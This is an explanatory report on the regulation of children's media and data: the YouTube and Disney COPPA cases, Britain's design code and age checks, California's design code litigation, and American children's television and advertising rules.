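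Fairplay, an advocacy group that helped bring the original complaint, argues in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids, Creators* that fears about lost content were overblown because children need good programs more than an endless supply. That is reasonable with respect to the number of videos, but the measures of quality fell too. These measures are rough, since toddlers may enjoy a compilation of songs they already know, and YouTube's removal of playlists probably made compilations more useful. The loss of captions is harder to dismiss, because they help deaf children follow a video and can help others learn to read.

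### The burden on creators

In July 2019, two months before the settlement, advocates warned the FTC not to shift the work of compliance from Google to video creators. According to Common Dreams' *Advocates Who Filed Privacy Complaint Against Google/YouTube Laud Improvements* (2019), they thought many children's channels would not voluntarily give up personalized advertising, because Google warned channel owners that doing so could significantly reduce their revenue.

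The settlement put creators in a difficult position because the FTC treats each channel as an online service whose owner is strictly liable, even if the owner did not know that the data collection was illegal. Yet Collins observes that creators do not control what YouTube collects and cannot negotiate their share of the revenue. Fairplay wanted Google to give makers of good children's videos a larger share and to spend a promised $100 million fund on content without advertising.

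The other dissenting commissioner objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019) that the order did not make YouTube check the labels. She called it a fence "with only three sides". She expected famous companies such as Mattel and Hasbro to label honestly, because they had much to lose and earned most of their money from toys. But small or foreign channels had little reason to fear the FTC and would lose money by labeling their videos honestly. YouTube would lose money too, because it takes 45% of the advertising revenue, and it could point to a false label as evidence that it had not known a video was for children.

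Simons and Wilson agreed that creators might have little incentive to label honestly, and promised a sweep of YouTube channels for violations. They opposed requiring the software because Google could comply with a half-hearted version, which might also restrict videos meant for adults. Collins gives the example of a David Attenborough film about sharks, which is suitable for children but not directed to them. Simons and Wilson also said the labels would not become a safe harbor, because the FTC could bring a new case if it found other evidence of what YouTube knew.

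### Disney's labels

In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Disney, a company much like the ones Slaughter had expected to behave well. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) concerns the tens of thousands of videos Disney had uploaded to more than 1,250 YouTube channels. Disney's policy was to choose a label for each channel and leave it on the channel's videos. Clips from the *Cars* films therefore carried the made-for-kids label on the Pixar Cars channel, but very similar clips on the main Pixar channel did not. The government alleged that, as a result, YouTube collected data from children and showed them targeted advertising on Disney's behalf.

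In June 2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, including some from *Frozen* and *Toy Story*. Disney kept its policy, and the government alleged that the mislabeling continued.

Disney settled for $10 million. At the maximum penalty the FTC announced in 2019, the 300 videos whose labels YouTube corrected would alone have cost Disney about $12.8 million.

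The Disney case shows that self-labeling can fail without the deliberate deceit that Slaughter feared. Disney saved itself the work of judging each video by setting one label for a whole channel, and the resulting mistakes brought in advertising money. YouTube's software corrected the labels on hundreds of videos, but those corrections did not change the policy that had caused the errors. The case does not show how common false labels are, because the government did not say what share of Disney's videos were mislabeled. It also provides no evidence about the small and foreign channels that worried Slaughter most, which are a harder test of self-labeling.

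The settlement requires Disney to review whether each video it posts to YouTube should be labeled "made for kids." Disney may stop if YouTube adopts age assurance that can determine the age or age range of all its users, or if YouTube no longer lets creators apply the label, according to Brandenburg's *FTC Puts Content Creators On Notice In $10 Million COPPA Settlement* (2025). A federal judge had approved the order by the end of December 2025, according to Subscription Insider's *Court Finalizes Disney COPPA Order* (2026). With age assurance, YouTube could protect a child who watches a mislabeled video, but it would also have to establish the ages of its adult viewers.

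## Britain's children's design code and its American copies

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code covers any online service that children are likely to use, even if nobody has labeled it a children's service and its operator does not know any user's age. The code has applied in full since September 2021. California and several other American states have copied it, and California's version has been in litigation for most of the time since it was enacted.

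### What the British code requires

Parliament ordered the code in the Data Protection Act 2018, after Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, campaigned for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote the code and enforces it. The code protects everyone under 18 and applies to social media, games, streaming services and internet-connected toys. It covers services "likely to be accessed" by children, which the ICO interprets as more probable than not. A chess site designed for adults is therefore covered if many schoolchildren use it.

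There are 15 standards. The main ones require a company to

- treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration when it designs the service;
- assess the risks to children before launch and reduce them;
- establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risks, or give every user the protections meant for children;
- start children on high privacy settings, with location tracking and profiling off, unless it has a compelling reason to do otherwise;
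- collect only the data it needs for the part of the service the child is using;
- avoid "nudge techniques", such as a big bright button for sharing data beside a small gray one for refusing.

The binding law is Britain's general data protection law. Departing from the code is not an offense in itself, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken that law. A company may protect children in other ways, but it must be able to show that it did. The maximum fine for breaking the law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

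A game with a map that shows players one another's locations illustrates how this design duty differs from a consent rule. Under COPPA, the company could leave the map on for a ten-year-old once a parent had agreed, and it would have no duties to a 14-year-old. Under the British code, the map is off by default for both children, without a parent having to read a notice. If either child turns it on, it must switch off again when the session ends. The code is not a ban, because a child can still change most settings.

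### What four companies changed

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) is the most careful attempt to measure the code's effect. Steve Wood collected the child privacy and safety changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced on their websites between 2017 and 2024, and sorted them by the risk each addressed and the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Example | Number, 2017–2024 |
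|---|---|---|
| By default | A teenager's account starts as private | 63 |
| Tools | Parental controls | 37 |
| Information | Guidance and prompts for children or parents | 21 |
| Support | Ways to report harmful content or behavior | 7 |

Of the 128 changes, 42 came in 2021, the year the code took full effect. Meta announced 61 of the changes. Almost half of the 128 were default protections. The most important changes included private accounts, limits on targeted advertising to children and adjustments to recommendation systems. Only 16 dealt mainly with contact, such as messages from strangers, although some of the 41 that Wood classed as addressing several risks may also help with contact.

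Wood concluded that regulation was driving the companies to make significant changes. The peak in 2021 supports him, and so does the kind of change, since private accounts and limits on profiling are close to what the code requires. But Wood had no comparison group, and in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on Instagram and teenagers. Some of the announcements may have been a response to that scandal.

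Wood is also not neutral. He is a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, and the research center that published his work is a joint venture of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, which Kidron chairs. But he listed every change, so readers can check his count.

### From defaults to tools

Wood repeated the exercise for 2024 to 2026 with a much larger group of companies. He examined 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, and recorded 108 changes (5Rights Foundation, *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*, 2026). At the four large companies, the most common kind of change had shifted from default protections to end-user tools, usually parental controls. Wood had warned in his first report that few parents use these controls.

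Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the four companies had already built their default protections and were now putting visible effort into features that are "easier to announce and harder to verify". Default protections still ranked first among the other platforms, which fits her suggestion that newer companies were following the path the big four took.

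The reversal is less alarming than it sounds, because Wood counted new changes rather than the protections in place. A company can make teenagers' accounts private by default only once. If it did so in 2021 and added a parental dashboard in 2025, its teenagers have both, but the later count includes only the dashboard and so shows a move toward tools. The figures contain no evidence that the four companies withdrew their earlier defaults. They may, worryingly, have stopped adding defaults while other features remained risky, and Wood did find that serious risks persisted, including compulsive use.

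Age assurance spread widely in the same period. Wood found it on 46 of the 70 platforms, most often as facial age estimation. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026) adds that 11 platforms still relied on self-declaration alone, and that independent auditors had checked few of the measures. It was unclear whether British and European regulation had caused the changes at the AI companies.

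Both counts have gaps. Wood wrote to 50 companies for the first report, and eight sent partial replies. When he approached the platforms for the second report, five replied, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to answer. He therefore relied mostly on announcements, which cover what companies wanted credit for and omit changes they made quietly. Each announcement counts as one, so a new help page counts as much as a private setting for millions of accounts. Companies often did not say in which countries a change applied.

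Even a perfect list of the changes companies made would not show whether those changes protected children. To learn whether a private account protects 13-year-olds, for example, a researcher would need to know how many strangers contacted them before and after the change, and the companies hold that information.

### Age checks under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces, added rules on what children see to the design code's rules on their data. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to keep children away from it with "highly effective" age assurance, a standard that a self-declared birthdate does not meet.

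Companies responded quickly. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the six months before. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all had checks, as did most of the top 100.

Ofcom also found that many sites that introduced checks lost much of their traffic, while some sites without them became more popular. Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age check, and children could find them through a search engine. Sites that added checks could therefore lose advertising revenue to competitors that ignored the law.

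Evidence from families is more discouraging. The British nonprofit Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents for *Are children safer online?* (2026). Of the children, 46% said age checks were easy to bypass and 32% said they had bypassed one. According to Euronews (2026), a 12-year-old boy drew a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and a facial age check passed him as 15. As with Facebook in 2011, some parents sided with their children, and 26% said they had allowed a child to get past a check.

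Ofcom, by contrast, concluded that circumvention "appears low", though it warned that people may not admit to it. The findings may differ because Ofcom examined stronger methods of separating adults from children, while Internet Matters asked about age checks in general, including the birthdate boxes that COPPA made common. AVPA, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, points out in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the most common way to bypass checks was to give a false birthdate, which 13% of children reported doing.

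False birthdates don't account for all the children who bypassed checks. If 32% of children had bypassed a check and 13% had entered a false birthdate, at least 19% had used only other methods, such as someone else's identification. The law firm RPC notes in *Online Safety* that the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose in the six months after the checks began. Adults who did not want to show a website their face or passport may account for part of that rise.

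Some of the social media services that children use most infer a user's age from behavior on the platform. Ofcom also suspected that some of these systems had failed to identify large numbers of children.

None of this settles whether children are safer. Internet Matters found that 49% of children had experienced harm online in the past month, including seeing violence and content promoting unrealistic body types. That single figure doesn't show whether harm is rising or falling. Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement* notes that the researchers did their work soon after the new protections began.

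In June 2026, without waiting for better evidence, the British government announced a ban on certain social media services for under-16s, which it expects to start in spring 2027. It also plans to keep under-18s away from sexually explicit chatbot features. The ban will need checks that can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. That is much harder than recognizing that a 30-year-old is an adult, because age estimates from facial scans are often wrong by several years.

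### Codes as ceilings

The Online Safety Act contains a safe harbor. Under section 49(1), a company that takes the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the duty those measures address. COPPA's safe harbor relies on private programs to certify companies, but in Britain the regulator writes the recommended measures.

Posos Devrani argues that this turns the codes into "ceilings rather than floors". Suppose a video service learns from its own research that a feature keeps 12-year-olds awake until two in the morning, and Ofcom's code has no measure for that feature. The service can follow the code, leave the feature unchanged and still meet its duty. Wood also wants Parliament to remove the safe harbor. Borrowing from product safety law, he would have Ofcom approve the risk assessment for high-risk features before children can use them, and he would add independent testing.

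The reply is that companies need to know what the law demands of them. A small games studio can follow a list of measures but may not be able to guess what a court will later consider safe enough. Definite measures also give Ofcom a benchmark. The measures are only recommendations, so a company may protect children in another way, but it must record what it did instead. Ofcom can recommend stronger measures by amending its codes, although it will usually be slower than a company that redesigns its app every month.

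There is little evidence so far for the ceiling argument. Posos Devrani cites the shift from defaults to tools, but the act's duties to children began only in July 2025, well into the period Wood studied. The argument therefore relies mostly on reasoning about incentives. A compromise would keep the safe harbor for risks the codes address and deny it for dangers a company has found itself. That would bring back an old problem, because a company could then protect itself by not doing the research.

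### California's copy in court

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) confirms that the act followed the British model. It covers businesses whose services people under 18 are likely to use. A service meets that test if it shows any one of six signs, including audience figures, advertisements aimed at children, and cartoons. The penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

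NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Each side has won some rulings in the case.

1. In September 2023 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while a case continues, against the whole act.
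2. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the act's risk assessments and returned most of the rest to the district court. The Supreme Court had just held in another NetChoice case that anyone who attacks a law as a whole must consider all of its applications.
3. In 2025 the district court blocked the whole act again. It reasoned that a company could not tell whether children were likely to use its service without judging the service's content.
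4. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the second block. Pozza, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*, date the effect of the ruling to April 3.

In the latest ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit noted that children might also use ride-hailing apps, ticket sellers and payment services. A company can count its young users from its traffic data without judging anything it publishes. NetChoice had examined only companies that publish content, so it lost on this point because it had not proved enough. The judges did not declare the act constitutional.

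NetChoice did better against the limits on data use and on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate a user's choices). These provisions depended on terms such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children". The judges could not tell from the act whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings would count as detriment. A company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of a single child. Family courts apply a "best interests" test to one child whose circumstances they have examined, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service.

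The first standard of the British code is the best interests of the child. British regulators can apply this principle because they explain it in guidance and no British court can strike down a statute for vagueness. An American legislature that copies the principle word for word risks a lawsuit. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that the same terms appear in other states' design codes, although EPIC says in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that newer versions in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid them.

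California has since rewritten its act. The replacement became law on September 10, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act*.

| Part of the 2022 act | After the March 2026 ruling | In the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment of risks to children, including harmful content | Blocked | Absent |
| Age estimation, or children's protections for everyone | In effect | Kept, with age signals from app stores and operating systems |
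| High-privacy default settings | In effect | Kept, without an exception for a "compelling reason" |
| Limits on profiling and other uses of data | Blocked as vague | Kept, without the "best interests" test |
| Ban on dark patterns | Blocked as vague | Kept for designs that extract data or weaken privacy |
| Ban on "materially detrimental" uses of data | Blocked as vague | A duty to take reasonable steps against listed harms |

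The text published by CalMatters (2026) covers psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child", which addresses the judges' worry about a single sensitive user. It also doubles the maximum penalties. An earlier draft banned profiling by default, without exceptions. Industry groups objected that platforms use personalization to filter harmful posts out of teenagers' feeds, and the final text allows profiling that is necessary for a child's safety, privacy or education.

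### Age checks for pornography

While California's act was still in litigation, the Supreme Court made age checks much easier to defend. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors, as Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains. The Court upheld the law 6–3 on June 27, 2025.

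The result depended on which test the Court applied. Strict scrutiny, which few laws pass, requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work. Intermediate scrutiny requires the law to advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

In 2004 the Court applied the stricter test to a similar federal law and found it likely unconstitutional, largely because parents could install filtering software instead. In *Paxton* the Court chose the intermediate test, which does not require a state to use the least restrictive method, so the availability of filters no longer defeats such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) draws the same contrast. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought that four earlier decisions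 required strict scrutiny, because adults have a right to see this material and the law burdens them because of the material's content.

### Why the courts treated the rules differently

The Texas law and the blocked parts of California's act both aim to protect children from harm online, but they require very different things of companies. American states have long been allowed to keep sexual material from minors even where adults may see it, and the Texas age check enforces that kind of restriction. A website can also work out whether it meets the Texas law's threshold of one-third sexual content.

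California's risk assessment required a company to consider whether its service might expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content and to plan how to reduce the risk. Much of that content would be lawful for children to see, such as a news report about a war or a discussion of eating disorders. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that the state was probably compelling companies to express opinions about speech and pressing them to restrict it. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch welcomed the decision and stressed that privacy rules that do not depend on content often survive court challenges.

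NetChoice challenged California's requirement to estimate ages, relying on *Paxton* to argue that any age check burdens speech. The Ninth Circuit replied that visitors must pass the Texas check before they can see the content, whereas California's law lets a company skip age estimation if it gives everyone the children's privacy settings. A rule that lets a company choose strong defaults for everyone is therefore easier to defend than one that makes it identify every visitor.

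The cases suggest that rules for companion chatbots are more likely to survive in court if they impose concrete duties, such as turning off the use of a child's conversations for advertising. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, a general duty to keep chatbots from saying anything harmful to a child would face the objections that led courts to block California's risk assessment requirement.

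American judges have since become more receptive to child-protection rules that are not about pornography. In June 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a dispute over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, see this as the spread of age checks that critics of *Paxton* had feared.

In August a district judge in California refused to block a state law that prohibits services from showing minors personalized "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The judge reasoned that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The ruling does not bind higher courts, but if they accept that reasoning, states will have much more freedom to regulate how a service is designed.

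## The educational programming rule for American television

The rules for websites and apps mostly restrict what companies may do with children. The Children's Television Act of 1990 also requires stations to provide educational programs for children. At first, many stations met this requirement by describing ordinary cartoons as educational.

### A duty tied to the license

Commercial stations make their money from advertising, and educational programs for children attract little of it. Children are a small audience with little to spend, and age divides that audience further, since a program that teaches a four-year-old will bore a ten-year-old. Even so, in 1984 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, decided to leave children's programming to the market (Timmer, 2019, *Changes in the Children's Television Marketplace, the Children's Television Act*). By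 a former ABC executive's count, the three big networks together offered 11¼ hours of educational children's programs a week in 1980 and 1¾ hours in 1990.

Congress responded with two rules in the Children's Television Act of 1990. The first caps advertising during children's programs at 10.5 minutes an hour on weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. It applies to cable operators as well as broadcasters, and the FCC enforces it for programs aimed at children 12 and under.

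The second rule applies only to broadcasters. When a station asks the FCC to renew its license, the FCC must consider how far the station has served children's "educational and informational needs", including with programs specifically designed for that purpose. A station cannot broadcast without a license, so in theory this gave the FCC great power. But Education Week (1992) reported that advocates complained the law lacked effective enforcement, because the FCC almost never took away a license over programming.

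In 1991 the FCC defined educational programming as anything that furthers the "positive development" of children up to 16 "in any respect". Neither the act nor the FCC set a minimum number of hours, and the FCC did not say what time of day the programs had to air.

### *The Jetsons* as education

Kunkel and Canepa (1994), in *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, examined what 48 stations told the FCC when they applied to renew their licenses in 1992. The stations claimed to air an average of about three and a half hours a week of programs specifically designed to educate children, but many of the programs had questionable educational value. The titles Kunkel collected included *G.I. Joe*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* and *The Jetsons*, according to the FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995).

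The FCC found much the same when it informally reviewed more than 320 renewal applications. Stations had claimed credit for *Super Mario Brothers* and for *Wheel of Fortune*, a game show for adults. In 1993 the FCC concluded that the stations' performance did not match the act's long-term aims. In 1995 it admitted that it could not tell how much educational programming was on the air, because the surveys relied on stations' own descriptions of their programs.

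The National Association of Broadcasters objected that stations had filed the 1992 applications soon after the rules took effect. In its own survey, stations reported an average of 3.6 hours of educational programming a week in 1993, up from about two in 1990. But the survey, like the applications, relied on the stations' own claims, so it could not show whether the programs were educational.

Some of this was probably confusion rather than bad faith. The definition accepted positive development "in any respect", so a station could argue that almost any cartoon with a kind character qualified. The schedules are harder to excuse. Studies cited in the FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) found that stations aired about 20% of their educational programs before 7 a.m. At 6 a.m. on a weekday, 1.3 million American children were watching television, compared with 5.1 million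 an hour later, so stations gave up little valuable airtime by meeting the obligation early in the morning.

### The 1996 repair

In 1996 the FCC adopted a narrower definition of what it called core programming. To count, a program had to

- be specifically designed for children 16 and under, with education as a significant purpose;
- air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.;
- appear every week at a regular time;
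- last at least 30 minutes;
- carry an on-air label identifying it as educational;
- have a written educational aim and target age, which the station had to put in a public report.

The FCC added a guideline of three hours of core programming a week, which worked as a safe harbor. If a station averaged three hours, the FCC's staff could approve that part of its license renewal. A station with slightly less could still get staff approval by showing an equal commitment in other ways, such as educational specials. Any other station had to persuade the full commission, which could delay the renewal. Most stations chose to air the three hours.

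Stations also had to prepare a quarterly report and name an employee to take comments from the public. The FCC hoped that parents would use the labels and reports to pressure stations, so that the agency would rarely have to judge a program itself.

Anyone can check most of the new definition with a clock and a program guide, except for "significant purpose", the part meant to exclude *The Jetsons*. For that part, the FCC said it would ordinarily rely on broadcasters' good faith and review a program only as a last resort, but that a short moral tacked onto the end of an entertainment program was not enough.

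### How educational the labeled programs were

To test the new rule, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania evaluated 44 programs from the ten commercial stations in the Philadelphia area during the 1998–99 season (Schmitt, 1999, *The Three-Hour Rule*). Trained coders watched three episodes of most programs and judged whether each lesson was clear, well integrated, engaging and relevant to children's lives. They rated 33% of the programs highly educational, 46% moderately and 21% minimally. Results were similar for 91 programs from elsewhere in the country.

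The next season's results were nearly the same. *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?* (Jordan, 2000) found that 77% of episodes met the FCC's guidelines and 23% were minimally educational. The stations averaged 3.4 hours a week. They had moved programs out of the hours before dawn, but often dropped Saturday episodes to make room for sports.

The revised rule worked best where the FCC had set a number, and had less effect on what stations chose to teach and to whom. The largest networks preferred stories about friendship and honesty to science or mathematics. Only 7% of the programs were for preschoolers, while 36% were for teenagers. NBC's entire lineup was for viewers aged 12 and over and included *NBA Inside Stuff*, a basketball program. The FCC had noted in 1995 that older children have more money to spend and that the advertising caps do not cover programs made for them.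 This gave NBC an incentive to choose teenagers, though Jordan's study does not show whether that was its reason.

Later evidence was worse. In 2008 the advocacy group Children Now published a study by Dale Kunkel, the researcher behind the 1994 paper, and a colleague. They rated 13% of episodes highly educational, compared with 29% ten years earlier, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Children's Television Act* (2011). Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar* notes that Kunkel was a longtime critic of the broadcasters. Researchers in another study used different criteria and rated about 40% of children's programs high quality, so the share depends heavily on the scoring.

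Counting hours requires less judgment. In the 2008 study, 59% of stations offered only the three-hour minimum and 3% offered more than four hours, the Illinois News Bureau reported. Staff at some stations told the GAO that quality was not a high priority when they chose these programs and that meeting the minimum mattered more.

Total hours rose between 1998 and 2010 in all eight markets the GAO examined, mainly because there were more stations and channels. In Charleston, South Carolina, one station supplied more than 82 of the market's 108 weekly hours.

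These studies rated programs and counted hours but did not test whether children learned anything from the programs. The GAO showed the on-screen label, "E/I", to 90 parents in focus groups. Of these, 44 recognized it but only two knew what it meant, so the rest could hardly have used it. When the GAO explained the system, parents in every group saw a conflict of interest in letting stations label their own programs.

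### Enforcing a number and enforcing a judgment

The two halves of the act make a useful comparison, because the same agency enforced both against the same stations.

| | Educational duty | Advertising caps |
|---|---|---|
| What a station must do | Serve children's educational needs | Stay within 10.5 or 12 minutes an hour |
| What it takes to check | An opinion about a program's content | A stopwatch |
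| How cases usually began | An outside group challenged a renewal | The station reported itself |
| Typical result | The FCC avoided judging the content | A written warning or a small penalty |

In the license renewal rounds that began in 1996 and 2004, the FCC recorded about 7,000 violations of its children's television rules by more than 600 stations. The GAO found that 5,332 of these were for too much advertising. The rest concerned other advertising rules or missing paperwork. Penalties came to almost $3 million, or roughly $430 per violation.

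These figures don't show that stations ignored the caps more often than the educational duty, because nobody can count violations of a duty that has no clear boundary. When the FCC spot-checked about 25 stations a year from 2000 to 2004, it found only one advertising violation. Stations usually reported their own violations because they had to certify their compliance when they renewed their license, and a false answer could bring a larger penalty or cost them the license.

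Cable television shows how much the renewal process mattered. The same time limits applied, but cable operators did not have to renew a license in this way or report whether they complied, so the limits did little good despite being precise. By 2011 no cable operator had ever reported a violation, yet one of the FCC's few checks, in 2003, found that a single cable network had exceeded the limits 591 times.

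The educational duty led to one very large penalty. In 2005 the United Church of Christ asked the FCC not to renew the license of a Cleveland station owned by Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster. The station had listed the telenovela *Cómplices al Rescate* as its core children's program, but the church argued that the show was for general audiences. Another group brought a similar challenge in San Francisco.

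In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million and accept two years of conditions to settle complaints that covered 24 stations over 116 weeks, according to Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint*. One commissioner called it the largest fine in the FCC's history. Univision was selling itself to investors at the time for about $13.7 billion, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007). The sale needed FCC approval, and the FCC generally does not let licenses change hands while complaints are pending.

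The payment was only about 0.2% of the sale price, and delay would probably have cost the company more. Advocates had already benefited from a pending sale in 1995, when Westinghouse promised more educational programs on CBS, which it was trying to buy, and advocacy groups dropped their challenge to the purchase. Walsh (1995), in *FCC Urged To Set Standards for Children's TV*, reports that two Republicans in Congress asked whether the FCC's chairman had improperly pressured the company. An agency that can delay a sale can obtain promises that it might not have the power to order.

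The FCC was more cautious when it had no sale to delay. In 2015 it renewed the licenses of several stations despite complaints about their programs. Broadcast Law Blog (2015) reports that experts disagreed about whether the programs were educational, and that the FCC declined to substitute its judgment for the stations'. Although the challenge failed, it changed what the stations aired, because they had dropped the programs after the complaints arrived.

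In renewal applications filed between 2020 and 2023, Univision disclosed that 41 stations had also exceeded the advertising caps during *Pokémon*. This time the FCC did not need an outside group to complain or an expert to judge the cartoon. It held up the renewals until the company agreed to pay $300,000 and improve its procedures, according to Winslow's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*.

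### The First Amendment objection

Broadcasters argued that the government may not order anyone to transmit speech it approves of. President Reagan had vetoed an earlier version of the act on First Amendment grounds, and the Justice Department also considered the law unconstitutional. When the FCC proposed a three-hour minimum, the broadcasters' association said the agency had never before required stations to air a set amount of programming of a kind the government defined.

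The FCC answered in its 1996 order that the public owns the airwaves. A station gets free and exclusive use of a scarce frequency, and the Supreme Court had held that public obligations may come with it. The Court had also allowed much heavier burdens, such as keeping indecent programs off the air when children were likely to be watching. The FCC added that a program on any topic and from any viewpoint could count, and that the three hours were only a guideline, since a station could try to show that it had served children in another way.

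The last point is the weakest. The Cato Institute's *Regulation in Newspeak* replied that a station that ignored the guideline took a risk, because it would then have to prove its case before the full commission. Most stations treated three hours as the requirement, which supports Cato's argument.

The argument about scarce frequencies is stronger in court, though critics say it is less convincing now that viewers have hundreds of other sources. Because of this argument, judges apply intermediate scrutiny rather than strict scrutiny to rules on broadcast content. Timmer concludes that the three-hour guideline would probably survive a challenge on that basis, and that only the Supreme Court can abandon the scarcity doctrine. AI companies do not use scarce public frequencies, so a legislature that wanted to require educational content from chatbots would need a different defense.

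The objection shaped the rule without winning in court. FCC officials told the GAO that they had deliberately kept the definition of core programming broad because a more exact one might look like government control of content. So the vagueness that let stations relabel cartoons was partly a legal precaution.

### The 2019 relaxation and the move to other screens

In July 2019 the FCC loosened the rule. Before the vote, it reasoned that children now had plenty of programs on cable and online (Shields, 2019, *Relaxed FCC Rules Could Send Children's Programs on a Trip*). Stations may now start core programming at 6 a.m., the hour the FCC had rejected in 1996. They may also move some of it to secondary digital channels, count a limited amount of specials and short segments toward the requirement, and report once a year instead of every quarter.

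The relaxation did not change the basic amount of educational programming required or the advertising caps. CommLawCenter, a law firm's blog, describes a minimum of 156 hours a year, which still averages three hours a week.

The FCC was right that the audience had moved. In 1996 it had defended the rule partly because more than a third of children lived in homes without cable. By 2007, 87% of households with a television subscribed to cable or satellite, up from 56% in 1990. A 2010 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation found that children were watching nearly half an hour less scheduled television a day than before, but almost an hour more of television programs on computers, phones and other devices. The advertising caps applied to cable and satellite but the educational duty did not, and neither applied online.

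Rosen (2020), in *New Kid Vid Rule*, supports the relaxation and cites an estimate that only 2.5% of households had neither cable nor internet. Opponents replied that free television still mattered to poorer families and that streaming services could track children and target advertising at them. The concern about tracking and advertising supports new rules on streaming more than it supports keeping the stricter broadcast rule. The FCC could not have extended the educational duty to streaming services under this act, because Congress had tied the duty to broadcast license renewal.

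## Limits on advertising to children

The American advertising caps, which Congress enacted in 1990, limit the minutes of commercials in a children's program, but not what companies may advertise. The FTC had proposed in 1978 to ban some television advertising to children. The proposal failed, and Congress punished the agency for making it. Quebec and Britain did adopt limits on what companies may advertise to children.

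### The FTC's 1978 proposal

Three advocacy groups had petitioned the FTC to act, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration supported them because of what sugar was doing to children's teeth. Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, recalls that children saw at least 20,000 television commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugared products. Westen ran the proceeding for the FTC, which proposed three measures:

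1. a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand that a commercial is selling something, at first defined as those under eight;
2. a ban on advertising the foods worst for teeth to audiences with a significant share of children aged 8 to 11;
3. a requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to those older children also pay for health or nutrition messages.

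The FTC may act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead, and Westen's staff argued that any commercial misleads a four-year-old who does not know it is a commercial. Unfairness is broader, because a practice can be unfair even if every word of the advertisement is true. On this theory, it was unfair to advertise to children who could not recognize a sales pitch, and to advertise candy to ten-year-olds who recognized the pitch but could not weigh a treat now against tooth decay years later. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, objected that the FTC was relying mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, instead of deception, which was better established and had clearer limits.

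In 1980 the FTC told Congress that it would treat a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. Congress later made this the legal definition. The test makes parents central to the argument, since they can avoid the injury from a cereal commercial by not buying the cereal. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, argues that the agency succeeds when it targets practices that parents cannot control, such as commercials urging children to phone Santa Claus at $2 for the first minute. Westen replies that if parents made the decisions, companies would not spend $15 billion a year advertising to children.

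### The industry's campaign and the 1980 law

Companies raised $16 million to fight the proposal, equal to about a quarter of the FTC's budget. The opponents included cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting companies, and farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Cigarette makers also helped because they expected to be targeted next. Westen thinks it was a mistake to put all the remedies into one proceeding, because this united opponents who would otherwise have fought separately or not at all.

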